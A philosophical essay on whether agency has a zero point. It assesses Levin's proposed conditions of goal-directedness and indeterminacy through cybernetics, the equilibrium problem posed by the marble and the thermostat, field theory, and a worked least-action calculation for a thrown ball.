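# Minimal Criteria for Agency: Goal-Directedness, Indeterminacy and the Question of a Zero Point

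## The proposal: a scale of agency and two minimal conditions

Agency is the capacity of a system to act in pursuit of goals. Adult humans have it on almost any account, and few people would deny it to a dog digging for a bone, but people disagree about simpler systems. In the late 1950s the biologist David Rogers filmed a white blood cell crawling among red cells after a zigzagging bacterium, which it caught and engulfed. The science writer Philip Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, remarks that viewers can hardly help seeing a predator and its prey. It is harder to say whether the cell really has a goal, and the same is true of a thermostat or an electron. Gradualism is the view that such cases differ by degree, with no sharp line between having agency or cognition and lacking them.

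It is not obvious what lies at the lower end of such a scale. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the developmental biologist Michael Levin (2022) asked whether the scale contains a "true '0'", meaning no agency at all, or only ever smaller amounts. Very little agency could easily be mistaken for none, just as physicists long took neutrinos to be massless because their mass is so small. A true zero of agency would be like the mass of a photon, which is exactly zero on the standard theory.

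Levin then suggested that a truly minimal agent can pursue goals and is not fully constrained by local forces. He added that even single particles meet both conditions to some degree. For goals, he pointed to the principle of least action, which says that a system's actual path between two fixed endpoints makes a quantity called the action stationary, often a minimum. For freedom from local forces, he pointed to quantum indeterminacy, the fact that quantum theory generally gives only probabilities for the result of a measurement on a particle. If he is right, an electron and a person are on the same scale, though very far apart. He put this tentatively, writing that one is "tempted to imagine" such an agent and that the two conditions "seem key", and he left for later work how the two capacities grow, or fail to grow, in rocks and in organisms.

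### The axis of persuadability

Levin makes the suggestion near the end of a long, mainly practical paper. His framework, abbreviated TAME, is meant for studying minds of any material or origin, including tissues, robots and hybrids of the two. It centres on an "axis of persuadability", which orders systems by the kind of intervention that changes their behaviour most efficiently. Levin marks four points along this axis.

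A mechanical clock is at the far left of the scale. Rewards and arguments have no effect on it, so anyone who wants to change its behavior has to alter the hardware, which requires knowing a good deal about how it works.

The next system on the scale is the simple homeostatic circuit, which holds a quantity steady by comparing its present state with a stored value, the setpoint. Here the experimenter has to know how to read and rewrite the setpoint, but not how the circuit will reach the new one. Levin's favourite example is the planarian, a flatworm that regrows whatever a cut removes. A middle fragment normally grows one head and one tail. Researchers used drugs or gene silencing aimed at ion channels to change the pattern of voltage across a worm's tissue. The worm still looked normal, with one head, but when they cut it, the fragment grew two. Further pieces, cut in plain water with no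 more drugs, also grew two heads, although nobody had altered the genes. Levin takes the voltage pattern to be a setpoint for anatomy, which the experimenters had rewritten without rewiring the animal.

The third waypoint is the trainable animal. A pigeon can learn to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Producing that behaviour by controlling the bird's neurons one at a time is far beyond present technique, but a trainer who knows nothing about neurons can do it with food, because the pigeon changes its own responses. Human beings are at the far right, because an argument can change their plans and values. The argument carries almost no energy, and its effect depends on how the listener interprets it.

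So the further right a system is on the axis, the less an experimenter needs to know about its machinery. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, a survey of artificial-life research, treats the axis as a measure of agency, with more persuadable systems having more of it. Persuadability here means the kind of intervention that works best, not how readily it succeeds, so a stubborn person who rejects every argument does not move closer to the clock on the axis.

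Levin insists that where a system belongs on the axis is an empirical matter. One has to try different tools on the system and compare the prediction and control they yield with the effort and knowledge they require; its composition and history do not settle the question. Placing a system too far right means, for example, attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat, which does not help predict what it will do. If a system is placed too far left, people end up micromanaging something that could have done most of the job unaided. There is no reason to say that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no theory of thermos cognition improves on basic thermodynamics. But nobody can predict from Newton's laws alone where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go next. A system's estimated position can also change. Computer models of networks of interacting genes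 show associative learning, and Levin infers that timed pulses of drugs might train the real ones, although biologists have usually assumed that only rewiring would change what such a network does.

He also says that a system's place on the scale depends on the observer. Here he follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means treating a thing as if it had beliefs and goals wherever that helps predict its behaviour. An observer with poor tools will rate a system lower than an observer with good ones. In *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, Bongard and Levin (2023) apply the same standard to computation. They hold that a thing is a computer, in a given context, to the degree that describing it as one helps some observer predict and control it better than rival descriptions do. They count cells and parasites as observers too. Levin and the bioethicist David Resnik (2026)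 keep this view in *Mind Everywhere*, the most recent statement of the framework. They argue that the detection of agency is fallible and not objective, and that it requires experiments that disturb the system, since complicated behaviour proves nothing by itself.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, distinguish having a goal from behaving as if one had a goal, and complain that Levin does not always make clear which he means. The ambiguity affects what it means for a system to have zero agency. If a system has agency whenever it is useful to describe it in terms of goals, then it has none only when no observer, with any tools, would gain anything from that description. Experiments could support such a verdict only provisionally, because someone may later have better tools, so the thermos is at zero only as far as anyone knows.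 But Levin's remark about particles rests on least action and indeterminacy, which belong to the physics of the particle. He does not argue that treating an electron as an agent helps anyone predict or steer it. He seems to use one standard for most of the paper and another for its lowest cases.

### Several floors in one framework

That may be why it is hard to say how much agency Levin assigns to the bottom of the axis. It begins with clocks, which he describes as among the simplest physical systems on a continuum of agency, but he does not say whether a clock has a little agency or none.

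Elsewhere in the paper, Levin sets the minimum at a feedback loop. He calls homeostasis the "minimal component of agency" and gives the example of a cell that measures its state, compares it with a setpoint and acts to reduce the difference. He suggests simple circuits of this sort as the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. A clock does not meet this minimum because it corrects nothing. Yet on the same page Levin recommends looking for transitional forms just below any minimal example, and says that a kind of minimal goal-directedness is present throughout physics.

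Particles come next, with a trace of both marks. Levin writes that piling particles together does not magnify what little they have, and that rocks are no more conscious than particles and "probably less". The comparison is about consciousness, but he offers it to illustrate a point about goal-directed and indeterminate activity, so he presumably expects something similar to hold there. If it does, the lowest place on the scale might belong to a boulder rather than to the smallest things.

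These claims can be partly reconciled if the feedback loop is the smallest unit from which organisms build larger goals, and particles have a still smaller amount of agency that only biological organisation amplifies. In the 2026 paper, however, Levin and Resnik draw the line differently. They say that not all matter has some degree of intelligence, which they define, after William James, as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. A system must at least have persistence and plasticity. They write that a thermostat has both and a piece of granite or a diamond has neither, and they deny that they are defending panpsychism, the doctrine that mind is present in all matter. Granite therefore scores zero for intelligence, but they do not say in that passage what an electron scores.

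### Agency, cognition and consciousness

Part of the confusion comes from the wording of the original question. Levin asks about a continuum of cognition, adds consciousness in brackets, and answers by describing a minimal agent. Cognition, consciousness and agency are different properties, and any of them could have a zero point where the others do not.

In TAME, cognition is the computing between perception and action, and it frees a system from its immediate present through memory and prediction. Consciousness is first-person experience, what it is like to be the system. Agency requires only action in pursuit of goals. A device that responds to the present temperature, with no record of earlier temperatures and no forecast, might have slight agency and almost no cognition. Levin and Resnik allow agents that are neither conscious nor, to any significant degree, alive, such as viruses, computer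 programs and corporations. Ball reports that biologists in general now rarely make agency depend on conscious intention, and he quotes Aristotle's remark that purpose may be present even where we do not see the agent deliberating. Levin gives general anaesthesia as an example of these properties separating within one body, since the person is temporarily gone while the cells stay healthy and continue to regulate themselves.

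Levin joins the three with an extra premise, that consciousness accompanies certain processes that spend energy on reaching goals. This premise lets him move from a minimal goal-directedness in particles to the suggestion that consciousness may have no true zero anywhere in the universe. Without it, we could not infer from an electron's trace of agency whether there is anything it is like to be an electron. He also cannot test the premise by his own methods, since he doubts that anyone can establish much about consciousness from the outside. Whether agency has a zero at least seems open to experiment, and that is the question from here on.

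### What the two conditions would have to do

A condition for agency is necessary if nothing can be an agent without meeting it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough. A proposed sufficient condition is too weak if it admits things that are not agents, and a proposed necessary condition is too strong if it excludes things that are. Webster's dictionary, which Ball cites, defines agency as the capacity to act or exert power. As a sufficient condition, this is too weak for biologists' purposes because it admits the Sun, which warms the planets, and any cyclone that flattens a town. Requiring conscious deliberation is too strong if bacteria are agents. Bourrat and Barron mention the view that only organisms with a nervous system can represent a goal, and note that some biologists find this too strong.

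Levin calls his two marks "key", which leaves open whether they are merely necessary for agency or jointly sufficient. If they are merely necessary, an electron could have both and still lack something else that agents need. Levin appears to need the stronger reading, on which the two are jointly sufficient, because he brings in particles while doubting that the scale has a zero. Levin and Resnik treat goal-directedness as a family-resemblance concept, with a list of typical features but no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Yet they state a necessary condition when they say what a system "must at least have" to possess any intelligence.

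Calling a condition too weak also presupposes some agreement about which things are agents. Ball reports that the philosopher Alvaro Moreno does not consider self-propelled particles in a laboratory dish true agents, because one cannot attribute goals to them. For anyone who shares that view, admitting electrons is enough to refute a condition. Levin would call this prejudging the matter; he and Resnik want results followed even where they offend long-held convictions about what can have a mind. The thermos example suggests a fairer test, which Levin already accepts. A condition is too weak if it admits systems for which talk of goals adds nothing to what physics already predicts.

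The two conditions themselves can now have names and a more exact form.

The compensation condition requires that the system reach or keep a goal state despite disturbance. Levin's general account of goal-directedness has two components, which biologists and philosophers had described before him. Persistence is returning to a course towards the goal after being pushed off it. Plasticity is reaching the same goal from different starting points or by different routes. In the passage about the minimal agent, he mentions only an ability to pursue goals. Whether least action amounts to persistence or plasticity is a separate question.

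The indeterminacy condition requires that local causes do not fully fix what the system does. This can mean two things. Levin's appeal to quantum theory suggests that nothing settles the outcome in advance. But he also writes that larger agents are less like mechanisms because their actions depend on more distant causes, through memories of the past and expectations of the future. A computer with a long memory could meet the condition in this second sense and still be fully deterministic.

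Levin joins the two conditions with "and". If both are necessary, and the indeterminacy has to be real and not just a matter of distant causes, then an ordinary thermostat is not an agent when the room temperature and its own wiring determine every switch it makes. This conflicts with Levin and Resnik's claim that a thermostat is an agent.

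## Reaching a goal despite disturbance: the first condition

The compensation condition is much older than Levin's framework. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo and Juliet. If nothing is in the way, the filings and Romeo both move straight towards what attracts them. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there instead of moving round its edge to the magnet. If a wall blocks Romeo, he climbs it or finds another way to Juliet. The filings' path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on accident. Romeo can vary his path to reach a fixed end, which James took to be the mark of a mind. Levin and Resnik take their definition of intelligence from the same book.

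### From Romeo to the torpedo

James's comparison doesn't explain how a mechanism could hold an end fixed. One answer came from wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, reports that the project failed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. The short essay that Wiener and Bigelow then wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

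Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call feedback negative when a system's distance from its goal controls what it does next, so that signals from the goal hold back actions that would overshoot it. Positive feedback adds to the original signal without correcting anything. A torpedo that homes on its target has a purpose of its own in this sense. A clock does not, even though someone designed it for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way, because it does not move towards a final condition. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight, so there is no feedback during the strike. Rosenblueth et al. still count the strike as purposeful, but they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two statements are consistent only if seeing the frog before the strike is enough to meet that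 requirement.

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel and the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff turned this into a general theory in the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, groups them with Rosenblueth and colleagues as "system-property" theorists. They held that a system has a goal because of how it is organised now, regardless of its evolutionary history or its designer's intentions. For example, a weapon can home in on people its maker never meant to harm. They also wanted to define goals without words like "goal" or "purpose", and persistence and plasticity seemed to make that possible. A falcon's hunting is plastic because it can pursue its prey from anywhere in the field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey does. Tugby defines a disturbance as anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not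 compensate.

Nagel's standard example was the proportion of water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water, and its muscles change how fast they release it, until the proportion returns to that level.

### The condition in symbols

Let X be the set of all states a system could be in, B a set of starting states within X, and T a smaller set of target states within B. Let D be a set of disturbances. The system meets the compensation condition for T if, from every state in B and under every disturbance in D, it reaches T within some stated time, and returns to T if a disturbance pushes it out. A system is more plastic the larger B is compared with T, and more persistent the larger D is. Braithwaite's similar measure, variancy, is the range of circumstances in which the system would still reach the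 goal.

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines what he calls an optimizing system in nearly the same way. Such a system tends to move from a broad "basin of attraction" to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it along the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess with an arbitrary number while the program is running, it still ends at 1.41421356, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if changed in this way. A team of builders with a blueprint is also an optimizing system, because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back in the morning.

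Flint's definition excludes some systems. If someone moves one billiard ball a few inches while the others are in motion, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite nudged out of its orbit stays in the new one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the target states are the same as the starting states, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

Both definitions mention disturbances separately from starting points. But a single push that leaves the system inside B adds no further requirement, because the system then starts again from another state in B. Persistence is a further requirement only when the disturbance lasts or changes how the system moves, as an open window does.

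### A room, a thermos and a marble

Suppose it is 5 degrees outdoors and a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outdoor air. Keeping the room at 20 degrees takes 1,500 watts. Someone then opens a window, and the loss doubles to 200 watts per degree. A heater that always gives 1,500 watts can keep the room only 7.5 degrees warmer than the outdoor air, so the temperature falls to 12.5 degrees.

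If we replace it with a 4,000-watt heater and a thermostat that switches the heater on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5, the heater runs about three-eighths of the time with the window shut and about three-quarters of the time with it open. The room stays within half a degree of 20 even with the window open. The heater's power limits this persistence. If the outdoor temperature falls to minus 5 while the window is open, holding the room at 20 degrees would take 5,000 watts, so the heater runs continuously and the room settles at 15.

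The thermostat corrects for disturbances with the same kind of feedback loop as Levin's homeostatic cell. It switches the heater according to the gap between its reading and the setpoint, and the warmer air then changes the next reading. It responds to the error whatever the cause, so it doesn't need to detect an open window. It will also compensate for a draught or a crowd of guests that its designer never thought of.

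A badly adjusted feedback loop can also increase the error it is meant to correct. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light, overshoots, corrects too hard, overshoots further on the other side and finally misses the light. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

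A thermos has no such loop. Suppose someone fills one with coffee at 80 degrees and leaves it in a room at 20. The coffee cools to 42 degrees after ten hours and to about 23 after thirty. If the owner adds boiling water or ice, the contents still drift towards 20. Similarly, a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and rolls back if someone flicks it.

Lasting disturbances do not separate these cases, because the formal condition does not restrict the choice of T. If the room cools to 12.5 degrees, the coffee's temperature approaches 12.5. If someone tilts a round bowl whose curve has a radius of 20 centimetres by 5 degrees, the marble comes to rest about 1.7 centimetres from a mark painted at the old lowest point. The thermos and the marble therefore fail if T is 20 degrees or the painted mark, but they pass if T is "the same temperature as the room" or "the lowest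 point of the bowl".

### The marble as a counterexample

So the condition appears too weak. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Marbles in bowls and pendulums that swing to rest are both persistent and plastic, as is almost anything else that returns to an equilibrium, yet hardly anyone thinks they have goals. Nagel himself saw that if nearly every process counts as goal-directed, the concept distinguishes nothing and is superfluous. Bedau adds that a broken system would count as having the wrong goal. If the thermostat's switch sticks in the "on" position with the window shut and the outdoor air at 5 degrees, the room settles at 45 degrees and returns there after every disturbance, but nobody would say that 45 degrees was the goal.

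Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. He then adds a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, gravity alone will not get the ball past it, but the robot can lift it over. The ball alone and the ball with the robot are on one scale of robustness, with many possible systems in between. This works well as an account of optimization, although *Defining optimization* lists such cases under "attractors as boring optimization". It is less helpful for understanding agency, and Flint does not offer it as a definition of an agent. He regards a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent.

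Bedau argues that whether a system has a goal does not depend on anyone's interest in where it ends up. Caring about a marble does not give it a goal, he says, and there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody. Levin's test of prediction and control gives a clearer result for the marble. Saying that the marble is trying to reach the bottom lets us predict where it will stop without calculating its path, but knowing that friction drains its energy lets us predict this just as easily, so the goal adds nothing.

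### Four repairs

Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring independent variables, an idea that the Bulgarian study *Телеология и Живот* (Teleology and Life) traces to Sommerhoff. Variables are independent if, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The position of a marble in a bowl fixes the force that pushes it back, so position and force are not independent. The amount of water in the blood and the rate at which the kidneys work count as independent because the body's organisation links them, not the laws of nature alone. Patrick Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, notes that Nagel counted variables as independent relative to the laws known at the time, and saw no harm in this. Nagel had also pointed out that people once regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed because they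 thought each was seeking its natural place.

Bedau tries several readings of the requirement and finds that none works. If a system only needs to be governed by two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes the length of the band while gravity pulls on the bob. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes that pendulum but not one with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum fails, but so does the blood-water system, since the kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. Making the causes more indirect does not help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs from a balloon and whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it still has no goal.

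Nagel's last version is more defensible. It requires the disturbing and restoring forces to be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau replies that one can also take apart a marble and bowl by shattering the bowl, after which nothing balances the disturbing forces. But disconnecting the governor cuts a link between measurement and correction, and the engine can still run. A marble and bowl have no such link, and shattering the bowl removes the slope that was pushing the marble back. If Nagel's version requires a separable link of this kind, it excludes the marble and comes close to requiring a control loop.

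The next revision makes that explicit by requiring a stored setpoint. This excludes the marble, the thermos and every pendulum on Bedau's list, but keeps the thermostat. One test for a setpoint is to try changing it. Turning the dial from 20 to 18 degrees changes the temperature at which the room settles. So does shining a lamp on the sensor. If the lamp makes the sensor read 3 degrees too high, a room set to 20 settles at 17. A more powerful heater warms the room faster, but to the same temperature. The lamp also shows that, strictly speaking, the thermostat controls its own reading and not the room. Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, holds that organisms too are collections of feedback systems that control what they perceive.

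Flint calls this property retargetability. A tiny change to a robot's memory can give it a different target, which it will reach just as well. No tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. Trees are in between, because changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells. The shape of a bowl differs from a thermostat's dial, even if someone calls it the marble's setpoint, because the shape also pushes the marble, while the dial supplies no heat.

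But the setpoint requirement may exclude too much. Suppose the kidneys remove water faster when the blood contains more of it, and the muscles release water faster when the blood contains less. The two rates will be equal at some level, and the blood will return to that level even if nothing in the body stores the figure of 90 per cent. If the system works this way, it fails the test, even though it was Nagel's model of a goal-directed system.

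A third proposal is that agents must use energy to reach their goals. Rosenblueth and colleagues restrict purpose to active behaviour, in which the object itself is the source of the energy in its output, and Levin and Resnik also say that agents expend energy to reach particular states. This excludes the marble and the thermos, which are passive, but not the magnetic pendulum if the magnet runs on a battery. Rosenblueth and colleagues also classify soaring flight as passive, because the bird controls energy that stays outside it. Oddly, a vulture circling in search of a carcass would then have no purpose as long as it did not flap. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch later wrote in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that energy had turned out not to matter and that what went round the circuit was information. The thermostat supports his point, since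 its switch uses almost no energy and the heater does the work.

The last repair returns to James's example of Romeo and requires that the system be able to move away from its goal for a time in order to reach it. In James's second example, air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same position swims down and explores until it gets out under the rim. The biologist Richard Watson, in an essay in *Biological Theory*, describes goal-directed behaviour in general as delayed gratification, in which a system forgoes a short-term gain, or puts up with short-term stress, for a larger gain later. Levin similarly includes in his account of intelligence the ability to avoid getting stuck in local minima, which are places that are better than everywhere nearby but not the best overall, such as the underside of the jar.

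A marble released at the rim can roll over a small bump on its way down, but this brief gain in height should not count as moving away from the goal, because the marble is only using speed it already had and its total energy falls throughout. With that proviso, the requirement excludes the marble, the thermos and the filings. It also excludes an ordinary thermostat, which never lets a room cool now to warm it better later, and the amoeba described by Rosenblueth and colleagues, which only follows the source it reacts to. Levin and Resnik put delayed gratification well up their list of features of intelligence, as something that more capable agents have, so making it a minimum requirement sets the minimum higher than they do.

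Bedau himself thinks that no condition on a system's causes will solve the problem, because the marble's movements lack a benefit. If an animal had an organ of balance made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, the marble would move as before, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because its movements would be good for the animal. Adding this norm would solve the problem, but it would mean giving up the system-property theorists' aim of describing goals in purely causal terms.

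### Goals without a setpoint

The philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea also count the falling or rolling object as goal-directed, but they separate having a goal from being an agent. In *Agency as Internal Control*, they defend what they call field theory, which holds that something is goal-directed when it moves within a larger field that guides it. Persistence and plasticity are the signs of this guidance. The entity does not need an inner representation of the goal.

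Babcock and McShea's main example is a dung beetle rolling its ball away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. The beetle uses polarised light in the sky to keep a straight course over stones and through grass. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view upwards, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Babcock and McShea argue that a stored map or a fixed series of steps would be fragile, because one knock could put the beetle permanently off course. Light from the sky is there wherever the beetle ends up, so the beetle can correct any mistake. They say the same of cells in an embryo, which find their places with the help of chemical gradients far larger than any single cell.

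A rock falling down a well is also goal-directed by this standard, though only minimally, because gravity guides it towards the bottom. Babcock and McShea call the rock "negligibly agential". Agency requires both the guiding field and the thing it guides to be inside the system. Babcock and McShea compare a swimmer carried out to sea by a rip current with one who swims out to get away from noisy children. Both move persistently away from the shore, but only the second swimmer's wants control the movement. A bacterium has some agency because it has structures that control its flagellum, the whip-like tail it swims with, while the rock controls no part of itself.

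This deals with the marble without a stored setpoint, but it has surprising results elsewhere. A hurricane has some agency, because its large rotary motion directs the eye and the eye wall inside it. A bacterium swimming aimlessly has more agency than one following a trail of food, since nothing outside is guiding it. Babcock and McShea welcome this conclusion and say that organisms do best when they give up some of their agency to the environment. But if agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, it is strange that an organism should have more of it when it has lost track of its food. They seem to be measuring independence from the surroundings rather than agency.

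In reply to field theories, Levin and Resnik argue that fields are useful but not sufficient, because cells still have to interpret them in light of past experience and preferred future states. Babcock and McShea partly agree. They say that the beetle's visual system and neurons are necessary, and that knowing the field is not enough to predict which things will follow it. A pebble under the same sky goes nowhere, so the difference has to be in the beetle, even if the beetle carries no map.

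### Accepting the thermostat

Levin and Resnik can call the thermostat an agent because they say that a goal exists wherever tools such as control theory are useful for understanding what a system does. They do not discuss the marble. The granite and diamond they exclude are easier cases, because a rock sitting still is not returning to any state.

Levin and Resnik's list of features does, however, contain a way to exclude the marble. They define plasticity more strictly than Nagel did, because they also require that an agent's goal be open to change, so that the agent is "not entirely hardwired". The marble fails this requirement. Their definition in effect includes the setpoint test, and this addition separates the thermostat from the marble more than persistence or plasticity in Nagel's sense does.

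They also answer the complaint that such systems are only following physics and chemistry. Every system has some underlying mechanism, they say, including the human brain, so finding one does not rule out a goal. They compare the critic to someone who denies that algorithms exist and tries to understand a computer from Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism. They note that an experimenter may not need to direct cells one by one. In one experiment they cite, a stimulus given during the first 24 hours led a vertebrate to regrow a leg over the next year and a half. Similarly, someone who reads a thermostat's dial can predict the temperature of the room without knowing the power of the heater or whether the window is open.

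In answering another objection, though, they concede that some low-level goal-directedness, such as homeostasis, might be best explained "with no mention of agency or intelligence". A thermostat is about the simplest case of homeostasis, so they call it an agent while allowing that the best explanation of it may not mention agency. This is consistent if "agent" means only a system that control theory describes well. But then calling the thermostat an agent tells us very little about it, and a critic who says that it merely regulates the temperature may disagree with them only about the word.

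### Agents that fail

The opposite objection is that the condition is too strong, because agents often fail to reach their goals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised it against the system-property theories in 1959 and again in a 1963 book. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. Scheffler pointed out that the other object may not exist. An explorer can spend a lifetime looking for the fountain of youth, even though there is no fountain for the explorer's position to be correlated with.

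If the theorist stops requiring success, it becomes hard to say what the goal was. Scheffler's example is a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The cat may be waiting for a mouse, but its behaviour is equally consistent with waiting for a bird. The same problem arises with the thermostat. On the night when the outdoor air is at minus 5 and the window is open, the heater runs continuously and the room stays at 15 degrees. Every dial setting from 16 upwards would have produced the same steady temperature, so an observer in the room that night could not tell which one the owner had chosen.

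Tugby considers the natural reply that we should ask what the system would do in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have gone after it. If someone had shut the window, the room would have warmed to 20 and stopped. The formal condition already takes such cases into account, because it covers every state in B and every disturbance in D, including those that never occur. A missile that misses because its target is too fast may still meet the condition if it would hit slower ones. A cat that gives up after an hour can meet it too, since persistence always has limits.

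This reply does not save every case. The machine that always overshoots the light would not reach it under any normal conditions, so there is no suitable B. In the fountain of youth case, T contains no possible states. Tugby also argues that the obvious ways of stating what a system would do either have counterexamples or become empty. A cat waiting for a mouse might run away if a very large one came out. One can add "provided that nothing interferes with its pursuit", but that comes close to saying that the cat would pursue its goal unless it did not. Philosophers had the same problem when they tried to define fragility as breaking when struck, because packing can protect a fragile glass. Many of them concluded that dispositions such as fragility are real properties that no list of "if" statements can replace, and Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness is a disposition of this kind.

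Levin and Resnik drop the requirement of success, since in their view an agent pursues a goal by acting to achieve it, whether or not it does or even could. An embryo that miscarries still had the goal of forming a child, and a political movement can aim at a perfectly just society that it will never bring about. But they need a way to identify the goal when the outcome does not reveal it, and a setpoint can provide one. If the owner sets the thermostat to 60 degrees, the heater will run all day without getting the room that warm, but the setting still determines the temperature at which it would switch off. The cat at the mousehole has no dial to read, so an observer has to infer its goal from what it does in other situations.

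## Whether the principle of least action gives particles goals

An electron has no dial showing its goal, so Levin needs another way to identify one. He relies on the principle of least action when he writes that goal-directedness is "apparently present even in particles". He does not argue for this but cites works in support, including Richard Feynman's 1942 doctoral thesis in physics, a history of the action principle for physics teachers, a 2008 paper called *Natural selection for least action*, and a reply to commentators that Levin wrote in 2020 with the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. He also cites *The Least Action and the Metric of an Organized System*, in which Georgiev and Georgiev (2002) use openly purposive language, writing that in any activity a system "spontaneously calculates which path will use least effort".

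### A ball in the air for two seconds

The action of a path is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the time the journey takes:

S = ∫ (½mv² − V) dt

Here m is the object's mass, v its speed and V its potential energy. To apply the principle, we fix the object's starting and ending positions and consider every path between them that takes the same time. On the real path the action is stationary, which means that a small change to the path does not change the action to first order. In simple cases the real path also has the least action.

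In *A special lecture*, given to undergraduates in the early 1960s, Feynman illustrates this with a driver who has to get from home to school in a fixed time. The driver could race off and brake hard near the end, or even reverse for a while, but the average velocity would be the same. Kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed, and the average of the squares is smallest when the speed is constant. So when there are no forces, steady motion has the least action, and Newton's laws also predict steady motion.

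Gravity introduces a trade-off. Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it at the same height 2 seconds later. One family of candidate paths has height a·t(2 − t) at time t, so the ball peaks at a metres after one second. If the acceleration due to gravity is 10 metres per second squared, the kinetic part of the action is 4a²/3 and the potential part is 40a/3. Subtracting the potential part from the kinetic part gives an action of (4a² − 40a)/3.

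| Peak height (metres) | Kinetic part | Potential part | Action (joule-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 53.3 | −32.0 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 66.7 | −33.3 |
| 6 | 48.0 | 80.0 | −32.0 |
| 10 | 133.3 | 133.3 | 0 |

Time spent high up lowers the action, because potential energy is subtracted, but going higher and getting back in two seconds takes more speed, which raises it. The action is lowest with a peak of 5 metres, which is how high a ball rises if it leaves the hand at 10 metres per second. Paths of other shapes have a higher action. For example, a ball that rose to 5 metres and came back down at the same constant speed would have an action of −25.

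The calculation uses the place and time of the catch, which are still in the future when the ball leaves the hand, and compares the real path with paths the ball never takes. The ball can easily seem to be heading for the catch and picking the best way there. *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) describes the system as seeming to "choose" its path. Pierre de Maupertuis, who announced the principle in the 1740s using a related but different quantity, drew a theological conclusion from it. Yet even he admitted that he partly shared many mathematicians' distaste for final causes in physics, which explain an event by the end it serves.

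### The same motion from local forces

The ball does not need any information about the catch. Feynman shows this by adding to the real path x(t) a small deviation η(t), which is zero at both ends because the endpoints are fixed. If we keep only the terms proportional to η, and let a dot stand for a rate of change in time, the action changes by

δS = ∫ (mẋη̇ − V′(x)η) dt = ∫ (−mẍ − V′(x)) η dt

Integrating the first term by parts gives the second form. The change has to be zero for every possible deviation, including one that is nonzero only near a single moment. So the bracket must be zero at every moment, which gives mẍ = −V′(x). The right-hand side is the force, so this is Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. The general version is the Euler-Lagrange equation. For the ball, the force is 10 newtons downwards at every height, whether or not someone will catch it.

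Feynman also explains why a law about a whole path reduces to a law about each moment. If a path has the least action overall, then every piece of it must have the least action between that piece's own ends, since otherwise changing the piece could lower the total. Over a very short piece, only the slope of the potential energy there matters, and that slope gives the force.

The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, in *Between Laws and Models* (2004), uses this equivalence to argue against final causes. Fixing the final state makes it seem that the end determines the path, but the equivalent equations suggest ordinary causes that act from one moment to the next, and he thinks this second reading is surely just as good. Because the two formulations agree about every observation, the ball's flight is no evidence that it has a goal, though the equivalence doesn't prove that it has none.

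### When the action is not least

The name of the principle is also misleading. Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, show that over a long enough time in most potentials, the action of a particle's actual path is a saddle point, lower than on some nearby paths and higher than on others. It is never a maximum, although Lagrange wrote that it could be. They compare this to a route along a great circle of a sphere, which is the shortest route between its ends only if it covers less than half the circle. *When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022) extends the result to some systems that do not conserve energy.

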